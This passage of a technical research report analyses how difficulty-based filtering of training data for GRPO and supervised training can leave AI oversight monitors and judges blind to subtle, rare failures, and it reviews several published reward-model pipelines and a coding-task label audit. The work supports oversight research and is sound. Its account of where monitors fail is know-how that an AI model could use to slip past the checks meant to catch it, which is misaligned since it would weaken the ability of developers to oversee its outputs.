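where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the model's raw outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The standard deviation is taken over the answers the model might give to x. If nearly all of those answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward is far below the best possible. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO, an older and widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

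A real overseer would probably say "faulty" occasionally. Suppose it does so once in a thousand rollouts, regardless of what it is reading. That verdict is usually the only success in its group of eight when the item is faulty, which gives it an advantage of 2.65, and the only failure when the item is sound, which gives it −2.65. If the pool contains equal numbers of faulty and sound items, these effects cancel, and the overseer's overall rate of reporting faults does not change. If most of the items are sound, training makes it report faults even less often. The overseer improves only if its rare reports occur more often on faulty items than on sound ones, or if its reasoning in those reports differs between the two.

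Razin and colleagues found the same obstacle in practice. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many inputs had nearly uniform but poor rewards, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model's results on them. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not solve the problem, but a short stage of supervised training worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

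Supervised training works because the developers supply the correct answer instead of waiting for the model to produce it. If the overseer gives the correct verdict a probability of p, the supervised signal on that verdict has strength 1 − p, so at p = 0.01 it is 0.99, close to its maximum. Song and colleagues explore another way to supply the missing information. They show the model a written critique of its first attempt, let it revise, and then train it to produce the improved answer without the critique.

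### Where the filter itself does harm

Items that produce no signal now may produce one later, so removing them permanently can lose more signal than removing them for a single step. Suppose practice on common faults raises the overseer's pass rate on the 200 subtle faults from 0.01 to 0.3. An online filter would then keep about 188 of them. If the developers had filtered the pool once before training, only about 15 would remain.

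Pass rates can change this much when models learn mathematics. Li and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, as it trained with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems it failed in all eight peaked near 95% early in training and later fell to around 20%. They argue against dropping the remaining hard problems, because much of a model's improvement comes from turning failures into successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training eventually enabled the same model to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. No one appears to have tracked an overseer's pass rates on subtle faults in this way, so the rise from 0.01 to 0.3 remains a conjecture.

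Experiments on math problems also favor temporary removal. In *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), filtering once before training brought only small gains, which levelled off as training continued. A method that permanently removed a problem the first time all attempts at it had the same result made training unstable and led to much worse performance on unfamiliar problems. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that selecting problems by their past results was unreliable, because it often picked problems that had since become easy.

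Some developers readmit some of the rejected items. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe that removes problems with uniform results after each pass through the data, but readmits the hard ones with a probability of 10%. If that probability applied independently on each later pass, a rejected hard problem would have a 41% chance of returning at least once in five passes.

Using another model to measure difficulty can help or hurt. An item with a subtle fault that the model catches 30% of the time will probably stay in the data until the overseer can learn from it, but an item whose fault both models tend to miss will probably be removed before training starts. A rule like that of Cheng and colleagues, which drops items that a strong model fails in all 16 attempts, would remove 85% of the items that the model has a 1% chance of passing.

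Filters that reject groups with mixed results can also do harm. When a subtle fault with a pass rate of 0.01 survives the mildest filter, which removes only zero-variance groups, its group has exactly one correct verdict out of eight 97% of the time. A rule that requires at least two correct verdicts discards these groups, even though, unlike zero-variance groups, they would have produced a learning signal.

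However, some signals of this kind are not worth keeping. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses why updates based on very few successes are noisy.

The lone correct verdict may also have been a lucky guess, a problem that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calls "spurious advantage". An overseer that labels code faulty because of a variable name would receive the full reward if the code contained an unrelated bug. A narrower band would remove some of these lucky guesses, along with the few cases in which the overseer found the fault.

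Filtering could do the clearest harm when the training method could have learned from the rejected items. For example, rejection sampling before the supervised stage, with eight sampled judgements per item, would leave no correct judgement to imitate for 92% of the subtle faults, although a worked example written by a person or a stronger model could have raised the overseer's pass rate.

Preference training raises a similar problem. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train a judge to prefer a correct judgement of an item over an incorrect one. Qin and colleagues show that the training signal is strongest when the judge most favors the wrong judgement, whereas the GRPO signal disappears in that case. A filter designed for GRPO would therefore remove some of the most useful items for DPO. Developers would still need a correct judgement for each pair, and a judge with a pass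 rate near zero can seldom produce one itself.

Other reinforcement learning methods besides RL-ZVP can also use uniform groups. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, scoring answers +1 or −1 without the group comparison that cancels the signal in GRPO. On two difficult benchmarks, the model then solved a larger share of problems at least once in 256 attempts than it had before training. Qin and colleagues trained a judge with a version of GRPO that gives the verdicts in a uniform group a small fixed advantage of 0.1 or −0.1, so these groups have some effect on the judge.

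### Rare failures that the overseer already catches

The filter would remove most examples of rare failures that the overseer already recognises easily. An overseer that catches a mass-deletion command 99% of the time will get all eight verdicts right on about 92% of such items, and the filter will drop those items as mastered. If the pool contains 20 of them, only one or two will remain, on average, after a given pass.

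An online filter provides some protection against forgetting. If the overseer's pass rate on these items fell to 0.8, about 83% of them would produce mixed results and return to the batch. By contrast, *ReNCE* (2026) describes a method for training problem-solvers that permanently drops a prompt once its pass rate exceeds 0.8. If an overseer were trained this way and later forgot how to recognise the deletion commands, nothing in the training data would correct it.

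There is some evidence that models forget what they stop practising. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right digit, and measured the share of test images that it labelled correctly at least once in several attempts. When this second stage concentrated on the rare digits, that share rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common digits.

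In the experiment, the more unbalanced the first stage was, the longer GRPO took to reach perfect training accuracy on the rare digits. An overseer that saw few examples of a failure in its earlier training may therefore need more practice on it during reinforcement learning.

However, the easy digits in this experiment were also the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a class that was both rare and easy, as the deletion commands are here. An overseer might forget such a class more readily, because few other items use the same knowledge. It might also retain the class if it learned to recognise dangerous commands in general and kept practising on other kinds.

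Chen and colleagues' results weaken the case for keeping mastered items in training. Even with easy problems kept in the training data, their model lost the ability to solve some problems and gained the ability to solve fewer new ones. When they stopped updating the model on problems it had solved in at least six of eight attempts, it solved 80.8% of a set of science and math problems at least once in 256 tries, compared with 77.9% under full training. However, its accuracy on a single try was 35.0%, compared with 38.9% under full training. Single-try accuracy is more relevant to an overseer that gives one verdict on each output, and that result favors continued practice on mastered items.

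### Sound outputs and the flagging threshold

Filters also remove sound outputs, which can change how much evidence an overseer needs before it flags something. In the worked example, the mildest filter reduces the share of sound outputs in the pool from 50% to 26%.

An overseer that maximised its accuracy would flag an output whenever a fault was more likely than not. Sound and faulty outputs are equally common in the original pool, so an overseer trained on it would flag any output whose evidence was more typical of faulty outputs than of sound ones. If the developers filtered the pool once, faulty outputs would outnumber sound ones by 2.8 to 1 in what was left. An overseer trained on the filtered pool would flag outputs on weaker evidence, including some that was up to 2.8 times as typical of sound outputs as of faulty ones. In use, where perhaps one output in a hundred is faulty, this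 would produce many false alarms.

This calculation follows from standard decision theory, but applying it to a real overseer is partly conjecture. The calculation assumes that the surviving sound outputs are typical. This holds in the example because all sound outputs have the same pass rate and chance decides which ones survive. In a real pool, the survivors would more often be sound outputs that look suspicious. Practice on these could make the overseer more careful about flagging, which would work against the shift.

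An online filter should cause less trouble because training can still correct the overseer's flagging threshold. Faulty items in the example initially provide 3.7 times as much learning signal as sound ones, so GRPO pushes the overseer towards flagging more, and it begins to misjudge ordinary sound outputs. If its pass rate on them fell from 0.95 to 0.7, 94% of the 5,000 would produce mixed results and push it back towards flagging less. After a permanent filter, at most 1,683 sound outputs remain to provide that correction.

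Rules that favor hard items can distort the balance between faulty and sound items much further. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter, applied before reinforcement learning, that kept only instructions with a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 0.4 over five attempts by a model. The developers were not training an overseer, but the same rule would leave about 1,484 faulty items and six sound ones in the pool above. An overseer trained on them could earn nearly the full reward by flagging every item.

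The shift can also go the other way if an overseer starts out flagging too much. It then finds the faulty items easy, so a permanent filter removes most of them and leaves mainly sound outputs, which teach it to flag less. Developers can partly correct either shift by rebalancing the two classes after filtering, as Xiong and colleagues did, or by choosing a new cut-off after training if the overseer gives a numerical score. Neither step restores the subtle faults, and a lower cut-off catches them only if the overseer already scores them higher than sound outputs.

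## Are judges trained on filtered data, and what did the filter change?

Developers filtered the training data for several published judges by difficulty, but their rules differ. Most rules drop items that a model always judges correctly. Some also drop items that a model never judges correctly, which is what removes subtle failures. In the only study here that trained the same judges with and without the easy items, dropping those items tended to help slightly on hard comparisons and hurt slightly on easy ones. No study appears to have made the same comparison for items that a model never judges correctly.

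### What each pipeline drops

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its own criteria for each request, critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B in a supervised stage followed by GRPO.

For the supervised stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each item three times. The filter discarded every wrong judgement and dropped the whole item if all three judgements were right. It also dropped items with three wrong judgements, because no correct judgement was left to imitate. If the model had a 1% chance of judging an item correctly, the item would be dropped for this reason 97% of the time.

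Liu and colleagues noticed that the model hardly ever judged some items correctly, so they added hinted sampling as a partial remedy. They told the model which response was best, had it judge the item once, and kept the judgement if the model picked that response. A hint can produce a worked example of a fault that the model would otherwise miss. However, with the hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The hinted and unhinted judgements totalled 186,000.

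The filter for reinforcement learning removed only the items that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judged correctly three times out of three. This left 237,000 items, including any that the smaller model always misjudged. But GRPO ran with four rollouts per item, so an item with a pass rate of 0.01 would produce mixed results only about 4% of the time. The paper does not give the size of the original pool, so the share that the filters removed is unknown.

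In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose 20,000 varied items from a pool of more than 4 million. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged each one, and they discarded the 6,228 items on which its verdict disagreed with the label. Then Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they planned to train, judged each of the remaining 13,772 items five times without writing out its reasoning. They dropped the 9,823 items it got right all five times, which left 3,949, about a fifth of the 20,000.

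R1 gave only one verdict per item, so the first step would remove half of the items that R1 had a 50% chance of judging correctly. The main R3 models were trained entirely by supervised fine-tuning, which has no zero-variance groups. Anugraha and colleagues dropped the easy items because they expected little training signal from them.

*EQA-RM* (Chen, Tan and Chen, 2025) trained a judge with 2 billion parameters to score an agent's answers to questions about indoor scenes, such as where a backpack is. The judge scores both the answer and the reasoning, using five video frames. There were only 697 training items. For the supervised stage, an auxiliary model evaluated each item several times. A filter then dropped items for which all or none of the evaluations came close to the reference score, and kept only the close evaluations of the remaining items. The paper does not report how many items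 were left.

The reinforcement learning stage of EQA-RM used all 697 items again. It also gave partial credit, with 0.84 for a score four points away from the reference and 0.64 for a score six points away. The judge could therefore learn from a group in which every score was wrong, as long as some were closer than others.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, selected training data by a different rule at each of three stages. They started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and about 80,000 pairs of responses. In the first stage, they ran GRPO and skipped zero-variance groups. The resulting model then judged each item several times, and they kept its best correct judgement for supervised training. In the last stage, they ran GRPO on every item that the newly trained judge had got wrong at least once, including items it always got wrong and items with a single mistake among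 many correct verdicts.

Two papers from 2024 used early versions of these rules. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues had language models write responses that contained serious errors but looked attractive, for example because they were full of specific details. The researchers then dropped the pairs that two models both judged correctly. This step and the removal of badly written responses together cut about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained a judge on its own correct judgements, then repeated the process with the improved judge. An item that the judge always got wrong was left out of that round's training but could be included in a later round.

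| Pipeline and stage | Drops items always judged correctly? | Drops items never judged correctly? | Model that measured difficulty | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, supervised | Yes, except with hints | Yes, except with hints | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 186,000 judgements |
| DeepSeek-GRM, GRPO | Yes | No | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 237,000 items |
| R3, first step | No | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 | 13,772 items |
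| R3, second step | Yes | No | Qwen3-4B | 3,949 items |
| EQA-RM, supervised | Yes | Yes | An auxiliary model | Not reported |
| EQA-RM, reinforcement learning | No | No | None | 697 items |
| ReasonGRM, first GRPO stage | For that step only | For that step only | The judge itself | The whole pool |
| ReasonGRM, supervised | No | Yes | The judge after the first stage | Not reported |
| ReasonGRM, last GRPO stage | Yes | No | The judge after the supervised stage | Not reported |
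| OffsetBias | Yes, if two models agree | No | GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter judge | 8,504 pairs |

The supervised stages permanently drop items that are never solved. The reinforcement learning stages mostly keep them, but a judge that has seen no worked example of a subtle failure will get almost no signal from such failures under GRPO. Hinted sampling and partial credit are the two features of these pipelines that could prevent this.

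Most of these judges compare responses, and the same filtering rules would remove more of the subtle failures from a monitor's training data. The three-sample rule in DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage would keep an item 75% of the time if the judge was guessing between two responses, but only 3% of the time if a monitor's pass rate on the item was 0.01.

### DeepSeek-GRM without its selected judgements

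Liu and colleagues trained the judge without the selected judgements to test what they contributed. The four benchmarks below measure how often the judge picks the best response. Reward Bench covers chat, reasoning and safety. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on answers that a program can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
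|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage and GRPO | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, without any selected judgements | 84.0 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Supervised stage only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| The same, without hinted judgements | 83.0 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| The same, without unhinted judgements | 82.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| The same, without either kind | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |

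(The paper prints an average of 68.0 for the version without hinted judgements, but its four scores average 67.7.)

The selected judgements improved scores by an average of 2.7 points before GRPO and 1.2 points after it, so reinforcement learning made up part of the difference. After GRPO, the gain was largest on Reward Bench (2.0 points) and smallest on PPE Correctness (0.4 points).

These figures measure the value of having worked examples, not of filtering them, because the version without selected judgements had no sampled judgements, only general instruction data. To test the filter, the researchers would have had to restore the items with three correct judgements and change nothing else. Switching off the whole selection procedure wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because it would also restore the wrong judgements and teach the judge wrong verdicts.

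The hinted judgements are slightly more relevant evidence, because they include items that the model could not judge unaided. Removing these judgements from the training data lowered scores by 1.5 points on Reward Bench and 1.4 on PPE Correctness, but only 0.3 on PPE Preference. This fits the idea that hard items are worth keeping when the developers can supply a correct judgement. But hinted sampling also covered easier items, and removing its output reduced the amount of training data.

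Xiong and colleagues found that imitating correct judgements was not enough to train their judge of mathematical steps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only by imitation scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The same model scored 36.2 after reinforcement learning with GRPO. A classifier that gave verdicts without reasoning scored 24.1.

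### R3 with and without the easy items

Anugraha and colleagues trained six models on the 13,772 items left after the first step and again on the 3,949 left after the second. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a direct test of a difficulty filter on judges. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from dropping the easy items. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse response has the more polished style. Chat Hard is a RewardBench subset of deliberately tricky pairs.

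| Model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench, Chat | RewardBench, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −2.3 | +1.2 | −4.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.4 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.6 | −0.4 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | −0.8 | +0.8 | −2.6 | +0.9 |

Training without the easy items made all six judges worse on both easy categories and better on Chat Hard, and five of the six improved on the hard part of RM-Bench. The overall RM-Bench average fell for five of the six, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a small loss and miss the trade-off between easy and hard items.

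The pattern is weaker in a second set of runs that used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. Five models had a LoRA version trained on each dataset. Dropping the easy items raised the score on hard RM-Bench comparisons for all five, by 0.3 to 3.0 points, but raised the Chat Hard score for only three. The loss on easy comparisons largely disappeared.

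The two datasets also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty. Training on fewer items could explain why the judges improved less on easy comparisons. It is a poor explanation for the gains on Chat Hard, because less training should leave a judge closer to its untrained score. Qwen3-4B scored 65.1 there before training and 76.0 after training on the larger set. The larger set may still have caused some overfitting.

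As a rough check on the effect of dataset size, a separate experiment by Anugraha and colleagues trained a LoRA judge, apparently from Qwen3-14B, on about half of the larger dataset. That judge scored 75.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 84.2 for the judge trained on the 3,949 harder items. This favors the filter, but the untrained model had scored 81.5, so something other than the amount of data may have gone wrong in that run.

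These results suggest that dropping mastered items from an overseer's training data can make it better at judging misleading outputs but somewhat worse at judging plain ones. They do not test the effect of losing subtle failures, because both datasets lacked the 6,228 items that R1 misjudged. Hinted sampling might have provided corrected reasoning for those items, but no R3 model trained on them in that form.

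The filters also changed the mix of data. The first step removed nearly 60% of the items from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses with quality scores, but only around a tenth of the pairs from a coding dataset. By the end, coding pairs had risen from 15% of the data to 28%, while another source, Preference Collection, had shrunk from roughly 2,000 items to about 120. If a failure type with 20 examples shrank at that rate, about one example would remain.

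### Training on the harder items alone

The last stage of ReasonGRM had mixed results on RewardBench. It leaves out everything that the judge reliably gets right, which might seem a good way to improve the judge on difficult cases.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original QwQ-32B | 95.3 | 80.5 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| After the first GRPO stage | 91.6 | 86.5 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
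| After supervised training | 92.6 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| After GRPO on the harder items | 96.1 | 83.6 | 90.8 | 92.3 |

(The supervised stage started again from the original model, so the second and third rows are separate models.)

In the last stage, which Chen, Gao and colleagues present as a final improvement, the overall score rose by 0.2 points. The easier Chat category rose by 3.5 points, but Chat Hard fell by 2.6 and Safety by 1.0, which is the reverse of the pattern in R3.

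Chance could account for some of the fall on Chat Hard, which amounts to about 12 of 456 comparisons. Another possibility is that many of the items a trained judge still gets wrong have faulty labels, and that training on these items alone gave the label errors more weight. The last stage was never run on all the items, so the effect of the selection itself is unknown.

### Filters and class balance

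A judge can also fail because its training data has an imbalance of sound and faulty items, even when no failure type is missing. Xiong and colleagues' judge could earn a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time. To measure how much balancing the data helped, they trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on data in which 56.5% of the steps were labeled "correct", and another on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. The judge trained on balanced data scored 60.5 on ProcessBench, and the other scored 47.9. The gap was between 11 and 14 points on each of the four parts of the test.

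ProcessBench is well suited to exposing this failure because its score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and on solutions with wrong ones. A judge that approved every step would be perfectly accurate on sound solutions but score zero overall. Xiong and colleagues report that the unbalanced judge became too optimistic, and that reinforcement learning strengthened this bias until training became unstable.

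They balanced the data by discarding some of the correct steps, which kept every faulty step. A difficulty filter may remove faulty examples too. In R3, about 5% of the items ask whether a single answer is "true" or "false". Before the filter removed the easy items, about 427 of these answers were false and 331 were true. Afterwards, about 87 were false and 130 were true, so the share of false answers fell from 56% to 40%.

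That shift is larger than the imbalance that hurt Xiong and colleagues' judge, but it affected only a small part of R3's data, and R3's judges were not trained with GRPO. Still, it shows that filtering for difficulty can remove a larger share of faulty outputs than of sound ones.

Xiong and colleagues also ran into zero-variance groups. Their judge gave four verdicts per item and quickly became so consistent that all four often agreed, and progress stopped after about 200 training steps. They eased the problem by loosening the limit on how far one update could raise the probability of an unlikely token, which kept the verdicts more varied. They had not filtered the steps by how hard they were to judge, yet the training signal still disappeared, which supports the view that GRPO itself is often the bottleneck.

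### Results by type of failure

None of these studies appears to report recall for separate types of failure. Liu and colleagues and Chen, Gao and colleagues report accuracy by benchmark or subject, and Anugraha and colleagues also report it by difficulty level. Park and colleagues come closest, reporting results for each of six biases, such as a preference for longer responses or for hallucinated content, on a test of 80 comparisons that they built. Each bias has only about 13 comparisons, so a single verdict changes its score by roughly 7 or 8 points. They also did not train a judge on the pairs that their difficulty filter removed.

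The partial breakdowns still show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some types of question falls. On one part of the EQA-RM benchmark, training raised accuracy from 32.4% to 45.8%. But accuracy fell from 29.9% to 22.0% on questions about the state of an object, such as whether chairs are tucked under a table, and from 29.4% to 26.1% on questions about spatial relations. Chen, Tan and Chen counted a score as accurate if it was within two points of the reference, so these figures do not distinguish missed faults from false alarms.

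In a similar case in R3, training on the larger dataset raised Qwen3-4B's average on RM-Bench from 74.0 to 80.6 but lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 66.7% on a test of whether news summaries were faithful to the original article. The judge trained without the easy items scored 66.8% on that test, so dropping those items was not the cause. Unfaithful summaries are a common kind of failure that an overseer should catch.

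Removing one kind of training data can also lower a judge's scores on other kinds of task. When Liu and colleagues left out all the training data based on a set of math problems, DeepSeek-GRM's score on the reasoning part of Reward Bench fell by only 1.3 points, from 83.8 to 82.5, but its score on Chat Hard fell by 7.9 points, from 78.3 to 70.4. A filter that removed one type of failure might therefore make an overseer worse at detecting another, and a developer could not tell which by counting the removed items.

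They also found that when the KL penalty was too small, the judge's performance tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, including the chat part of Reward Bench and the harmlessness part of RMB. They chose a penalty of 0.08, the largest they tried, because it was the most stable.

### Monitors in use

Frontier labs disclose much less about the monitors they deploy. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* describes the layers of its internal monitoring, and Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether it filters a monitor's training data by difficulty and, if so, which model's pass rate it uses or how many examples of each failure type remain.

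Judges in the same system may differ in whether and how filtering affected them. Developers usually train a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, by supervised learning on labelled examples. Supervised learning doesn't produce zero-variance groups, so the main argument for the filter doesn't apply. A model-based reviewer might be a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and has no training set of its own. Any filtering would then have happened during the general model's training, on tasks that may have had little to do with oversight.

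## Are never-solved items rare failures or faulty labels?

In SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks, about three-quarters of the tasks that a model never solved had a test that rejected correct solutions. The best argument for dropping never-solved items is that many have faulty labels, from which a model can't learn anything useful. But the faulty tasks that a pass-rate filter removed from SWE-Gym had provided almost no training signal, and the filter left in most of the faulty tasks that were harmful. We also can't tell from a pass rate whether an overseer failed an item because the label is wrong or because the overseer missed a real fault.

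### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

Each SWE-Gym task gives a coding agent a software project and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature. The agent writes a patch and earns a reward if the patch passes hidden tests. Before admitting a task, SWE-Gym's developers checked only that the original code failed the tests and that the project's own fix passed them. The tests could still reject other correct fixes, for example by requiring an error message that wasn't in the issue.

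Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to search for such tests. Both models rated every check that did not pass before the fix but had to pass after it, without seeing how often anyone had solved the task. If either model suspected a check, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the official fix in the suspicious detail. The check counted as faulty only if the alternative failed the tests when the agents ran them and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the ratings conflicted, each model usually reviewed the other's fix and the two debated the case.

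The opposite error is a wrong patch that passes. A patch counted as this error only if both models judged it wrong and a counterexample confirmed that it had broken something. The counterexample was a script that gave the same output on the original code and the official fix but a different output on the patch.

Of the 2,001 tasks that the models rated, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by having a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, a test rejected a correct fix in 57 of the 77 tasks that the model never solved (74%) and 85 of the 435 that it sometimes solved (20%). These counts exclude tasks that the audit could repair by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Including them raises the shares to 83% and 28%, leaving only 13 of the 77 never-solved tasks without this fault.

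The contrast held under other definitions. Counting only errors that both models confirmed gave 68% for never-solved tasks and 13% for sometimes-solved ones, and human labels from a separate study gave 61% and 21%. Two of the researchers also reviewed 45 suspected checks without seeing the audit's verdicts. They agreed with the audit on all eight from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved ones. The audit may therefore overstate the errors among sometimes-solved tasks, which would make the true contrast larger.

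Repairing tasks provides more direct evidence. In one task, the tests required an exact error message. Once the issue stated that message, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero. Across 154 repaired tasks, it gained an average of 2.1 successes per eight attempts, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a similar problem in a benchmark that people had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

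### Why filtering was no substitute for the audit

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The first set contained original tasks, the second contained audited tasks, and the third was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches. These three sets matched in difficulty, each with 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks. For the fourth set, they filtered the original tasks by pass rate, replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a task on two benchmarks.

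| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 | 1.4 |
| Original tasks, filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 |
| Audited tasks, extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | 4.5 |

Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than models trained on the original tasks. Filtering raised one score and lowered the other, with no gain on average. The result for the filter is uncertain because one of its three runs did unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, still below the audited set's.

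The filter helped so little because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. The original set had 142 tasks with tests that rejected correct fixes, and dropping the never-solved tasks removes 57 of them (40%). Over the three training runs, however, those 57 tasks produced only 21 groups with mixed results, while the other 85 produced 461. The filter therefore removes only 4% of the groups through which these faulty tests could influence the model.

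Each task came up about 7.5 times over the three runs. By that count, roughly 5% of the groups on never-solved faulty tasks had mixed results, compared with 72% on sometimes-solved faulty tasks. The earlier argument that dropping zero-variance groups does little harm therefore also implies that it is of little use for removing wrong labels.

The filter kept some faulty tasks, and these rewarded the wrong thing. One task required a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but its hidden test accepted only the project developers' exact text. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two earned the reward by reproducing the developers' sentence and four others failed only because of their wording, so GRPO trained the model to guess that sentence.

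The never-solved tasks that passed the audit were worth keeping, but a difficulty filter would have removed them along with the faulty ones. During training, the model solved them in 7.6% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for the faulty never-solved tasks. They accounted for 6.9% of the mixed-result groups in the audited set, while never-solved tasks accounted for 2.6% in the original set. The experiment cannot separate their contribution from the benefit of removing faulty tests, but it suggests that hard tasks with sound labels become useful as a model improves.

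Pass rates were even less informative about wrong patches that pass the tests. These made up 26% of the distinct passing patches on audited tasks, and their share ranged from 19% to 36% across difficulty levels. The extra tests caught about a quarter of them but had no detectable effect on benchmark scores. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them.

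### Do a few rollouts identify the right items?

A never-solved item is one that a model failed on every attempt in a particular set, and the model might solve it in another set. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* measured how often such labels repeat when the model tries again. The researchers used a model with half a billion parameters and 1,023 problems from MATH, and called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. With eight rollouts, a hard problem is one the model never solved, because one success gives a pass rate of 0.125.

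They measured agreement between two evaluations as the number of problems rated hard in both, divided by the number rated hard in at least one. The last column below converts this into the share of problems rated hard in one evaluation that would also be rated hard in a second, assuming both evaluations produce the same number of hard problems.

| Rollouts per problem | Agreement | Share called hard again |
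|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97% |

With eight rollouts, nearly a quarter of the problems that a filter drops as never solved would pass on a second try. The researchers estimated these agreement figures with a statistical model fitted to 128 rollouts per problem, so the last two rows are projections. They tested the fit by predicting agreement at 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring it. The measured values were 0.845 and 0.874, slightly above the predictions of 0.813 and 0.840. The number of rollouts needed depends on how many problems lie near the threshold, so it would differ for another model or dataset.

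Most of the instability came from sampling noise. With 32 rollouts, agreement was 0.80 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.75 between evaluations of separately trained models. Combining several rounds of measurement can reduce agreement if a problem must count as hard in every round. Splitting 128 rollouts into four blocks of 32 and requiring all four blocks to agree lowered agreement between repeated evaluations from 0.88 to 0.79. Pooling all the rollouts into one estimate worked better.

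The study also examined a rule from earlier research that excluded any problem that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. The rule excluded 218 problems. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them, or over half, at least once, although some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. The other 102 might not all be impossible, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time.

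Training also improved the model's performance on problems it rarely solved. Earlier research had called one group of these problems "unlearnable", but the average reward on that group rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, about a third of the rate for problems the same research had called learnable.

Unstable labels did not measurably harm training in the comparison of two difficulty definitions described earlier. The researchers trained five models under each definition and compared them with models trained after removing the same number of problems at random. But the experiment could not reliably detect effects as small as one point, and it covered only one small model and one subject.

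### Why the two cases look the same to an overseer

Both studies trained problem-solvers, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference. The argument for it is simple when an overseer chooses between two verdicts, because reversing a label changes the pass rate from p to 1 − p.

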